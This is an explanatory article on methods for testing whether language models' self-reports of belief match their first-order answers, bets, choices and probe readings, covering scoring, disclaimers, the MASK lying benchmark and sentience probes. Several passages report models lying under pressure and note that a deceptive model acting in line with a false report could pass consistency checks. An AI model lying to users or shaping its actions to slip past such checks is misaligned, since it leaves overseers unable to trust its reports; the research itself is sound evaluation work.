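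With open models, the tester can get q and r without repeats by reading the probability of "Yes" directly from the network, as *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* does. That paper's prompt allows only "Yes" or "No", though, so a model can't answer with a disclaimer. If a model reasons in writing first, the probability also depends on what it wrote, so the tester still has to sample several pieces of reasoning.

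The tester can find the margin of error by drawing 200 propositions at random from the 200, with replacement, recomputing the gap, and repeating this thousands of times. Each proposition drawn should come with all its answers, including those to its paraphrases and negation. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) explains that resampling single answers would understate the uncertainty when each question appears in many conditions. In the invented example, the 92% alone has a margin of nearly four points either way. A difference of 1.5 points may therefore be due to chance, and the tester would need more repeats or more propositions before claiming that the model has a gap.

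### Easy propositions

Suppose the tester adds 800 easy propositions, half true and half false, and the model gives the expected answers every time. Pair agreement rises from 92% to 98.4% and kappa from 0.84 to 0.97. The share of affirmed propositions that the model says it doesn't believe falls from 10% to 2.3%, and the typical gap falls from 12 points to between 5 and 6. Yet the model is no more consistent on the original 200 propositions. Only the exact test is unaffected, because the clashes are still split 12 to 4.

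Another problem with kappa is that it can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. If the 200 propositions had split into 180, 12, 4 and 4 instead of 108, 12, 4 and 76, pair agreement would still be 92%, but agreement expected by chance would be 88.6% and kappa only 0.30. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) ran into this problem when comparing a model's judgments of coding agents with those of human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation and −0.01 on another that was rare in the data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because its validation sets are deliberately skewed.

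Kappa can thus be high because the set is easy, or low because most of the answers are the same. Reporting results separately for propositions the model accepts, rejects, can't decide on and finds contested is more informative than any correction to the overall score. Almost every first-order answer in the accepted group is "Yes", so kappa is of little use there, and the share of "Yes" answers to the belief question is a better measure.

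### Disclaimers and missing answers

Now suppose that the tester had started with 240 propositions. For 40 of them the model answered the belief question with "As an AI, I don't have beliefs", and the tester dropped them to get the 200 in the table. The model had affirmed 30 of the 40. How the tester treats them makes a large difference:

| Treatment of the 40 disclaimers | Pair agreement | Affirmed without a matching self-report |
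|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 92% | 10% |
| Count them as "not yes" | 81% | 28% |
| Count them all as clashes | 77% | 28% |
| Count them all as matches | 93% | 8% |

Counting disclaimers as "not yes" also changes the split of disagreements from 12 against 4 to 42 against 4, which is statistically significant under any version of the exact test. But in 30 of those 42 disagreements, the model refused to claim any beliefs rather than denying a particular one.

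Many studies drop such answers. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) removed replies containing phrases such as "as an AI" and "I don't have", which left 76.8% of its 15,000 questions. That was reasonable for comparing the substance of the answers, but in a test of self-reports it could remove the main finding. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) makes this point about bias audits, where filtering out refusals also discards any difference in how often a model refuses different groups. The dropped questions are also often the interesting ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) kept only the survey questions that every model had answered, which excluded eight, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions.

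The last two rows of the table give the worst and best cases for pair agreement, 77% and 93%. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) computes similar ranges for the effect of liberal and conservative biographies on the ideology that models express. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the effect could lie between −0.045 and 1.146, depending on what the missing answers would have been, so even its direction was uncertain. When the range is that wide, asking the question differently is better than picking a convenient value within the range.

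A tester can also keep disclaimers as an answer of their own. With more than two possible answers, the squared gap for a proposition becomes

½ Σ_a (q_a − r_a)²,

where q_a and r_a are the probabilities of answer a to the two questions. If a model always affirms p, and responds to the belief question with "Yes" half the time and a disclaimer the other half, the result is ½ (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25. "No" and "I can't tell" should still count as one answer, or the formula would penalise a model for being undecided about p and correctly denying that it believes it.

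Asking again until the model gives a usable answer also drops disclaimers, and leaves no record of them in the data. Ning and Li accept every completed answer, including "UNKNOWN", and repeat a request only if it failed for technical reasons.

### Scoring credences

When the tester asks for numbers, each proposition i has a stated probability x_i ("How likely is it that p?") and a stated confidence y_i ("How confident are you that p?"). The simplest score is the mean absolute difference,

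(1/N) Σ_i |x_i − y_i|.

In three invented examples, a model's stated probability and stated confidence are (0.70, 0.60), (0.99, 0.97) and (0.50, 0.35). The absolute differences are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.15, and their mean is 0.09. The signed mean is also 0.09, because the stated confidence is lower every time. If the differences had gone in both directions, the signed mean would have been closer to zero. Correlation is a poor substitute for either mean, because a model whose stated confidence was always 0.2 below its stated probability would have a perfect correlation and a mean absolute difference of 0.2.

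These numbers also vary between conversations. If two answers to "How likely is it that p?" typically differ by 0.08, a difference of 0.09 between the two questions is barely more than the usual variation. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for each probability five times in separate contexts and averages the answers. Averaging reduces the noise but won't remove an effect of wording. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another, found that averaging helped only modestly, while small changes to the prompt could matter.

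A stated credence also differs from the probability of a "Yes". A model that puts the chance of rain at 0.6 may answer "Yes" to "Is it true that it will rain?" in every conversation, so x is 0.6 and q is 1. The tester should compare x with y and q with r, but never x with r.

### What to publish

A reader should be able to recompute the scores and see how far they depend on the tester's choices. A report of the test therefore has to state:

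- the exact model, the dates, the temperature, the system prompt, whether the model reasoned first, and the full wording of every question;
- the four counts for each group of propositions, with disclaimers and unusable answers listed separately;
- pair agreement, both repeat agreements, the number of repeats, and the mean squared gap with its margin of error;
- the gap between two wordings of the first-order question;
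- the propositions with the largest gaps, along with the model's answers;
- which significance test and which treatment of disclaimers the tester chose in advance, and what the alternatives would have given.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, takes the last requirement further than most. It excludes refusals from its main analysis and replaces them with the most common answer in another. It combines this choice with others to produce 48 versions of the analysis.

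## Checking the answers against choices and internal activity

Asking about a claim's negation exposes a model that answers "Yes" to everything, but not one that learned in training to misstate its view on a subject however the question is worded. Training shapes first-order answers as well as self-reports, so the two would agree in such a model even though neither reflected what it takes to be true.

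Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that a model answers a question about its beliefs by decoding an internal record of them. They think it gives an answer that is reasonable given its training. A cleverer prompt doesn't solve this problem, because the model can base its answer on anything in the prompt, including a request to be completely honest.

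Testers can look for further evidence in repeated answers to neutral questions, in choices that depend on whether p is true, and in the network's internal activity.

### Asking again without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how often models lie. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital and says so is therefore inaccurate but honest.

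Each of their 1,500 test cases contains a proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, often in a realistic document such as a press statement. To find the model's belief, they ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If all the answers are consistent, they treat those answers as the model's belief. Otherwise, they treat the model as having no belief about the proposition, so nothing it says about it can count as a lie. A second language model sorts the answers, and the resulting labels matched hand-assigned ones in 86.4% of 150 examples.

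The rule is strict. Suppose a model gives each of the five answers independently, and each fits p with probability 0.9 and fits not-p otherwise. The chance that all five point the same way is

0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so in 41% of such cases the model would count as having no belief, despite leaning heavily towards p. At 0.99 per answer, it would pass 95% of the time.

Larger models passed these checks more often, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that language models have beliefs worth studying. But part of the trend may arise because larger models also have more factual knowledge (the rank correlation between training compute and accuracy was 0.87). A model that has learned the poverty rate will give the same figure each time, while one that is guessing won't.

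A model that lies less often is not necessarily more honest. Under pressure, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The small Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1%, but it was clearly honest in only 13.9%. In the rest, it was evasive or had no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the cases in which a model had no belief. Larger models still lied more, though the relationship was weaker.

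When GPT-4o was asked afterwards, with the pressure removed, about what it had just said, its admissions and denials of lying matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly lying. This is encouraging for self-reports, but GPT-4o could have done it by checking its earlier statement against the facts, as Shoemaker's George could.

The procedure gives a more reliable first-order answer than a single question does. A tester can compare that answer with the model's answer to "Do you believe that p?" to check whether they agree. The procedure can't uncover a view that the model misstates in all five answers.

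### Bets against stated confidence

A model's beliefs should also affect its choices. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested this with bets on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence both from a figure it stated and from the probability it gave to answering "T" (it will happen) rather than "F". Then they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

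The right side of the bet depends on whether the model's probability for the event is above or below the market's. A model that puts the chance at 0.7 when the market price implies 0.8 should bet against the event, even though it rates the event as likely. None of the seven models chose the right side more than 79% of the time under any version of the test, and several, including the GPT models, chose the wrong side more than half the time.

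The models could generally bet sensibly on artificial cases such as a fair coin, so ignorance of betting doesn't explain the mismatch between their bets and their measured confidence. Learning from the market price doesn't explain it either. A model might raise its credence from 0.7 after seeing a price of 0.8, but it should still bet against the event unless its credence passes 0.8. Pal and colleagues also gave the models two different goals, one of which rewarded caution, and the directions of the bets under the two goals had a correlation of roughly 85 to 90%. Something fairly steady other than the measured confidence was therefore guiding the bets.

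They acknowledge that their ways of measuring confidence may be partly to blame. Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of measure can matter. They told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models stuck to them. A sensible model would stick more often to answers it is confident in and score +1, while a model that did the reverse would score −1. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when the researchers estimated its confidence by sampling repeated answers, and −0.89 when they used the probabilities of the answer tokens.

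### Whether a stated probability leaves anything out

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare a model's stated probabilities with its choices without needing to know what the model is trying to achieve. They ask whether the stated probability contains all the relevant information that the model acts on.

Take 100 invented patients, each of whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease. In separate conversations, it diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy. If the 30% sums up everything the model has to go on, the disease should be equally common in the two groups. But suppose that 20 of the 40 have it, and only 10 of the 60. The diagnoses then contain information about the patients that the stated probability left out. In symbols, the test is whether

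a ⊥ θ | p,

which means that once we know the stated probability p, the action a tells us nothing more about the true state θ. A cautious model and a reckless one can both pass, because caution affects how many people a model diagnoses at 30% but gives it no help in picking out the ones who are ill.

Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four diagnostic tasks with GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of task and model setup failed. To measure the size of the failures, they predicted the disease from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the others, though for two of those the margin of error included zero. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match the real frequencies didn't remove the failures,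 so they weren't only due to the models stating probabilities that were too high or too low.

A second test checks whether choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. The results were at least compatible with this for all 16 combinations except Llama on children with fever.

Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it states. A model that states random probabilities and makes random diagnoses passes the first test. A model skilled at deception could pass both by acting in line with its false report. Yamin and colleagues liken a pass to a failed attempt to disprove the report.

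### One hidden credence behind 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder, the latter of whom also worked on the previous study, treat the stated probability as just one of 16 noisy signs of a model's hidden credence, z. Their September 2026 study uses nine models and three kinds of case, with 500 cases of each kind: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment produced the higher average result.

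For every case, a model states a probability, rates the likelihood in two multiple-choice formats and makes 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision is plain, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 add instructions about when "yes" is worth it. The same instruction can take three forms:

- Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%.
- Assume that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary screening.
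- Accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

These come to the same thing for anyone who maximises the average result. A bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking when

r · z > 1 − z, or z > 1 / (r + 1),

which is 0.2 when r = 4. The study used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, for thresholds from 33.3% down to 5%.

Each decision follows the same rule as before, logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with its own α and β. The stated probability scatters around z itself:

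stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

This distribution has mean z, and a larger φ means less scatter. The distribution sets the scale of z, which could otherwise be any quantity that rises with the model's confidence.

Smolin and Wilder estimate α, β and φ on some of the cases. On new cases, they infer z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, or from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. The method could easily fail, because z alone has to account for everything the answers have in common, and a higher z can only make each "yes" more likely. Allowing two hidden numbers or more flexible curves did not improve the predictions.

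The main measure is concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, and predictions for highly capable models scored 0.8 to 0.95. For the best of them, predictions stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder estimated the rule on two kinds of case and applied it to the third. For example, a rule estimated on kidney patients and survey experiments helped to predict votes in Werewolf. They had to drop any case in which a model failed to give 16 usable answers, which left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

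For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, measured as improvement over chance. For example, if the combined answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, with chance at 0.50, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40 = 92.5%. A tester can therefore estimate a capable model's credence fairly well by asking for it once. In weak models, the stated probability was a significantly worse predictor.

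### Why the newer result qualifies the older one

Setting the probability of "yes" to one half in the decision rule gives the credence at which a model actually switches:

logit(z*) = −α / β.

The strongest model's switching points were close to the instructed thresholds in all three forms. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the form, and often required a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision.

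Suppose a model accepts a 4-to-1 bet only when its credence is above 0.4. With a credence of 0.3, it states a probability of 30% but turns down the bet, which is favourable at any probability above 20%. Judged against the ideal bet, as in Pal and colleagues' study, its action doesn't fit its belief. But its credence does guide its bets, because it would accept at 0.5. Its rule for turning credence into bets is unusual, though Smolin and Wilder note that one could defend such a rule as risk aversion.

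A mismatch between a bet and a stated probability is therefore weak evidence that a model has no belief. Needing better odds doesn't explain everything Pal and colleagues found, because it could make a model bet too little but wouldn't obviously make it bet on the wrong side. The two studies also tested different models, and the older one asked about future events and showed the models a market price. Its results may still hold for the 2024 and 2025 models it tested, but they are a poor guide to stronger ones.

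None of the 16 prompts asks what the model believes. A tester could add "Do you believe that this patient has kidney disease?" as a seventeenth and estimate α and β for it. If β were near zero, the self-report would be unrelated to the credence behind the model's choices, as one would expect from a model reciting a disclaimer. If β were large, z* would show how confident the model has to be before it says that it believes something. That would settle whether a model with a credence of 0.6 that says "Yes, it's true" and "No, I don't believe it" is merely using "believe" to mean a higher level of confidence.

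Herrmann and Levinstein argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that bets are poor evidence of what language models believe. A person's bet is revealing because the person wants the money, but a model can't receive money, and it isn't clear that it would care about it. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this objection, since a model's choices can depend on its credence whether or not it cares about the points. But a model that consistently acts in line with a false report would still pass a test that compares its reports with its choices, which is one reason to examine the model's internal activity as well.

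### How to train a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and estimates whether the model treats a statement as true. Training one takes four steps:

1. Collect statements whose truth is known, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya".
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, a list of thousands of numbers, for the last token. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the activations for earlier tokens can't reflect the whole statement.
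3. Fit a classifier that turns the activations a into a number between 0 and 1. The simplest is logistic regression, p = σ(α + β · a), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and β contains one weight for each activation.
4. Test the classifier on statements it hasn't seen, preferably about other subjects.

The probe does not take the statement or the model's reply as input, so in principle it can indicate that a model treats a claim as true even when the model answers that the claim is false.

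Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe of this kind, designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, for the model LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other subjects correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts. On negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised it only to 53–60%. The probes were evidently detecting something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negative ones.

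More varied training data can fix the trouble with negation, but a probe may still learn a property that usually accompanies truth instead of truth itself. Similarly, an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. It is hard to collect true statements that lack the accompanying properties. Testers need statements they can label with certainty, and nearly all such truths are also widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected "widely believed" would do just as well on them. Disputed claims would separate truth from these other properties, but nobody can supply the labels, and these are the claims on which a tester would most like to know what the model believes.

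Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that trains a probe without labels. The probe's values for a statement and its negation should add up to 1 without both being 0.5. The probes Levinstein and Herrmann trained this way met these conditions almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers they tried, the probes mostly learned to distinguish negated sentences from affirmative ones. Affirmative sentences got an average of at least 0.97 and negated ones less than 0.04, whatever the sentences were about.

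Even an accurate probe may not detect a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe could extract the right answer from information that the model has but doesn't use.

### Four conditions on a belief

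*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* turns these objections into four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and each leaves room for impostors if it is the only one a tester checks:

| Condition | What it requires | What could meet it without being a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | A representation of what is widely believed |
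| Coherence | The readings fit together across negations, combinations and rephrasings | A representation of what some other person believes, if that person is consistent |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for cities, numbers and other subjects | A representation of what textbooks say |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Information about one narrow subject that the model stores in its own format |

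Testing whether a model uses a representation requires changing the representation and seeing how the output changes. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted a model's activations from the "true" side to the "false" side while it judged statements such as "Paris is in France". If the model gets worse at judging, it was probably relying on what they changed. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more demanding test, which would make a model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false and then ask it what to take out in the rain. If the model switches from recommending an umbrella to recommending a newspaper, the representation guides its advice as well as its judgments of sentences.

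Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar. If someone edits a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should write "is" where it would have written "are". The expected effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, since an honest model and a deceptive one with the same belief would say opposite things.

### Probing denials of sentience

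*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (Caspar Kaiser and Sean Enderby, January 2026) uses probes to check whether models that deny being sentient are sincere. It tests open models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Kaiser and Enderby trained the probes on questions with known answers about people, language models and the model itself, such as "Is it true that humans can get bruises?" A model normally answers such questions truthfully, so a probe could score well just by predicting the model's next word. To prevent this, they first removed any question that the model got wrong. They then added two copies of each remaining question, one with an instruction always to answer "Yes" and one with an instruction always to answer "No". In half of these copies the model's answer is false, so the probe has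 to identify the true answer rather than predict the model's next word.

They compared three kinds of probe:

- Logistic regression, as described above.
- Mass-mean probing, which draws a line from the average activations for questions whose true answer is "No" to the average for those whose true answer is "Yes", and measures how far along it a new question falls.
- A method called TTPD, which looks for a general direction of truth and a separate direction for whether the question contains a negation.

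On known questions that they had held back, logistic regression was almost perfectly accurate, while the other two reached about 0.9 at best. For Qwen3-32B, the average probabilities of "Yes" on 51 questions about sentience were:

| Question about | Model's answer | Logistic regression probe |
|---|---|---|
| Humans being sentient | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Language models being sentient | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| The model itself being sentient | 0.16 | 0.09 |
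| The model itself not being sentient | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The probe gave no sign of a concealed belief in sentience. The largest Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B gave similar results. On questions about emotions, both the answers and the probe stayed at 0.03 or below for all three models.

The other two probes, mass-mean and TTPD, were less consistent. They averaged below 0.5 when the question was whether Qwen was sentient, which agrees with its denials, but also when the question was whether it was *not* sentient. The second result is weak evidence that Qwen privately doubts its denials, because these probes may be unreliable. When Kaiser and Enderby told Qwen to answer "Yes" to everything, the mass-mean reading for its own sentience rose from about 0.15 to 0.77, closely following the forced answers, while the logistic regression probe stayed below 0.35. The mass-mean and TTPD probes were also less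 accurate under forced answers on the known questions, which is a reason to distrust them whatever one's view about machine sentience.

GPT-OSS-20B said "Yes" to 71% of the questions about its own hearing, touch, smell and taste, and the logistic regression probe's results matched its answers. The model's written reasoning shows that, when asked whether "you can imagine sounds", it took "you" to mean people in general. The answer and the probe matched because both reflected this misreading, so a probe can't be relied on to detect when a model has answered the wrong question.

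Kaiser and Enderby assess their probes against Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Uniformity has some support, since probes trained on cities, animals and general knowledge gave nearly the same readings on sentience. Their case for use is weaker. They point out that the logistic regression reading stays fairly stable when the model is told to give false answers. This shows that the reading isn't just a copy of the output, but they would have had to alter what the probe detects to show that the model relies on it.

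Kaiser and Enderby's conclusion also conflicts with a 2025 study by Cameron Berg and colleagues, which found that suppressing internal features associated with deception and role-play in a Llama model made it more likely to claim consciousness. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that those features may track compliance with training rather than untruthfulness. Suppressing them would then give the model a new belief instead of exposing one it already had. They also suggest that Berg and colleagues' prompts, which told models to "focus on focus itself", may have put the models in a state that ordinary questions don't produce. Choosing between these explanations would require applying probes to models in that state.

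### When a probe and a self-report disagree

A probe is most useful when there is already a reason to suspect the answer. When instructed to say "Yes", Qwen3-32B affirmed with a probability above 0.99 that it had experience in addition to behaviour. The logistic regression probe gave the claim a probability below 0.01. In its reasoning, the model had written that it had to say "Yes" even if that wasn't factually correct. The probe, the reasoning and the instruction are all reasons to doubt the answer, so it is fair to set it aside.

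Without such support, a disagreement proves much less. Suppose a model gives 1,000 self-reports and misstates its belief in 20 of them. A probe that is right 95% of the time, and errs independently of the model, will disagree with 19 of those 20. It will also disagree with 49 of the 980 accurate ones. Only

19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 28%

of the disagreements are then real misstatements. With a probe that is right 99% of the time, the figure is 67%. And a probe's accuracy on bruises and cities may not carry over to free will or consciousness, where nobody can check it.

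When a probe disagrees with a self-report, a tester can start by testing the probe on that subject. If it gives low readings to both a claim and its negation, as two of the probes did for Qwen's sentience, then it isn't measuring anything coherent there, and the disagreement isn't evidence against the self-report. If the probe passes, the next step is to find a choice that depends on the claim. For example, a model might reply "As an AI, I don't have beliefs" when asked about Canberra, while a probe gives 0.98 to the claim that Canberra is the capital. If the model also sends someone who wants to visit Australia's parliament to Canberra, the disclaimer is a poor guide to what the model takes to be true. If it sends them to Sydney, the probe may have found information that the model stores but doesn't use. Implanting a belief in a model makes the comparison easier, because the tester then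 has some idea of what the probe should find.

The weight a probe reading deserves as evidence also depends on what a belief is. If a belief is a pattern of dispositions, an internal state that made no difference to anything the model said or did would not be a belief, however accurately a probe read it. Yamin and colleagues point out that many probes learn from labels supplied by people, which makes it harder to treat the probes' output as the model's own opinion. Outsiders also can't inspect the networks of many commercial models, so they can only check those models' answers against more answers and choices.

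## What agreement shows about self-knowledge

Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that it believes this, and its choices and internal activity fit both answers. Its self-report is then true, but may not come from self-knowledge. To find out whether the model knows its own beliefs, a tester has to determine how the model produced the self-report.

### Four ways to arrive at a match

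There are at least four possibilities:

- **Answering twice.** The model recalls or works out what the capital is, and bases both answers on the result. This is the transparency method, which Byrne turned into a rule.
- **Following a learned rule.** The model has learned from human writing that nobody should deny believing what they have just asserted. Once it has written that Canberra is the capital, it avoids saying that it doesn't believe so.
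- **Predicting a typical assistant.** The model says what it expects an AI assistant to say about its beliefs. Assistants generally know capital cities, so it says that it believes Canberra is the capital.
- **Using privileged access.** Something in the network registers that the model takes Canberra to be the capital, and the self-report depends on that.

Accuracy alone doesn't establish privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identified its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. A different model could identify that temperature just as well from the same prompt and sentence, so the clue was presumably in the text.

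With an easy question in an ordinary conversation, all four routes lead to the same answers. They come apart when the tester changes the test:

| Change to the test | Answering twice | Learned rule | Typical assistant | Privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the belief question in its own conversation | Match | No prediction | Match | Match |
| Choose claims on which the model disagrees with other assistants | Match | Match within one conversation | Clash | Match |
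| Write a false first answer in the model's name | Model disowns it | Model stands by it | Model disowns it | Model disowns it |
| Choose claims the model can only guess at | Model guesses again and may clash | Match within one conversation | Depends on what assistants usually say | Model can report that it has no view |
| Ask whether the model recalled its answer or worked it out | No better than an outsider | No better than an outsider | No better than an outsider | Better than an outsider |

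The learned rule makes no prediction in the top row because in a new conversation the model hasn't asserted anything about Canberra. The model would have to work out what it would say before it could apply the rule, so it would be answering twice.

Some developers let users write part of the model's reply, which makes the third row easy to test. The tester writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as the model's answer, then asks whether the model believes it. A model that only avoids contradicting its last assertion will answer "Yes", while one that reconsiders the question about Australia will answer "No". A "Yes" could also come from a tendency not to admit errors, so the tester should also plant some true answers.

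Claims on which assistants disagree are worth including in tests. Suppose a model shares the usual view on 190 of 200 propositions. If its self-reports only predict what a typical assistant would say, they will still match its first-order answers 95% of the time. The overall score won't show that all ten mismatches fall on propositions where the model's view is unusual.

A model may also produce its self-reports in different ways for different subjects. It could report a belief about capital cities by answering the first-order question again, but report a belief about free will by repeating what assistants usually say.

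### What models know about Moorean sentences

The study by Zheng and colleagues is the most direct evidence that models have learned a rule of this kind. The models generally ranked the fictional Robin's sentences, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", between coherent sentences and contradictions. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception when it reasoned in writing.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the models had only memorised that a certain string of words sounds wrong. They reworded the second half of each sentence, or inserted a harmless clause about another gate between the two halves. No family of models accepted the changed sentences more often than the originals, although a few individual models did. The models had evidently learned something more general than a particular wording.

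Their answers also depended on what Robin was doing. When she read the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 points with written reasoning and 40 without. The classroom setting alone can't explain these increases. The same change of setting raised acceptance of coherent sentences by only 6 and 15 points, and it changed acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half wasn't on the worksheet, by −4 and +10.

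Someone who understands why a Moorean sentence is odd should be able to connect it with what speakers are willing to say. Zheng and colleagues tested for this with 12 descriptions of Robin's situation. In one, she has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe that it is open. The models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, they rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow

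P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

Hearing a sentence should therefore rule out any situation in which Robin would never say it, but for most models it didn't. As speakers, the models mostly had Robin assert what she believed, even against her evidence, so in the situation just described she would say that the gate was *not* closed. As listeners, however, many of the same models took the Moorean sentence to mean that she was in that situation. With written reasoning, the listeners in each family accepted as possible between 27 and 58% of the situations that the same family's speakers had ruled out. Without it, they accepted 2 to 34%.

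The models' written reasoning suggests that their judgments often came from a rule about assertion instead. Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,741 examples of this reasoning, nearly half of which named Moore's paradox. When the models had no information about Robin's situation, they rejected the sentence by applying a rule about assertion in 70% of the examples. When the situation made the sentence reasonable, they usually accepted it by reinterpreting it, for instance by reading the first half as a report of what some notes said. No example contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it fits the mismatch between the models' speakers and listeners.

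These results all concern Robin, and the study never asked a model to assert something itself and then say whether it believed it. A person can know that a remark would be absurd coming from someone else and still make it, and most people avoid Moorean remarks without having heard of Moore. The results show that the models know the rule, but not that they use it when asked about their own beliefs. Planting a false first answer would test that better.

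### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

If a model has privileged access, it should know things about itself that other models can't work out. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues gave an early argument that some models have this access. They trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character of a reply would be, without reasoning in writing first. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first one and compared the two on new tasks.

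Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Even with more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by retraining it on replies from a Claude model. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they hadn't trained it on questions about the new behaviour.

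The advantage disappeared in some cases. Models couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would reply and then reads off the feature, which they call self-simulation. This fits the failure because self-simulation could work for a single word but hardly for a whole story.

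Self-simulation on a belief question is nearly the same as answering the question twice. Llama can predict its own answer to a question about Canberra by working out the answer, but if GPT-4o tries to predict Llama's answer the same way, it gets its own answer instead. A model therefore doesn't need to inspect its beliefs to predict its own answers better than an outsider does.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a different problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Similar models are better at predicting each other, and every model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so a model's success at predicting itself could just reflect this similarity. Its success should therefore be compared with that of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

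They compared two measures of what 21 open models know about grammar. One is the probability that the network assigns to each of two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ only slightly, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". This gives a direct preference,

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Song and colleagues also measured each model's stated preference by asking it about the sentences and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers. If models had access to their own probabilities, a model's stated preferences would match its own direct preferences better than they matched those of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs they used for this comparison, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word of a text, gave the same result, including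 on nonsense texts that had no right answer.

This is good evidence that the models weren't reporting their own sentence probabilities, but a sentence probability is not a belief. A network can give a grammatical sentence a low probability because it is long or its words are rare, which doesn't mean the network believes the sentence is ungrammatical. The result therefore leaves open whether models have access to what they take to be true. Comparing a model with a near twin is still a useful way to test agreement. On claims where the twins give opposite first-order answers, a model's self-reports should match its own answers. If they match the twin's just as often, the model is neither answering the first-order question again nor using privileged access.

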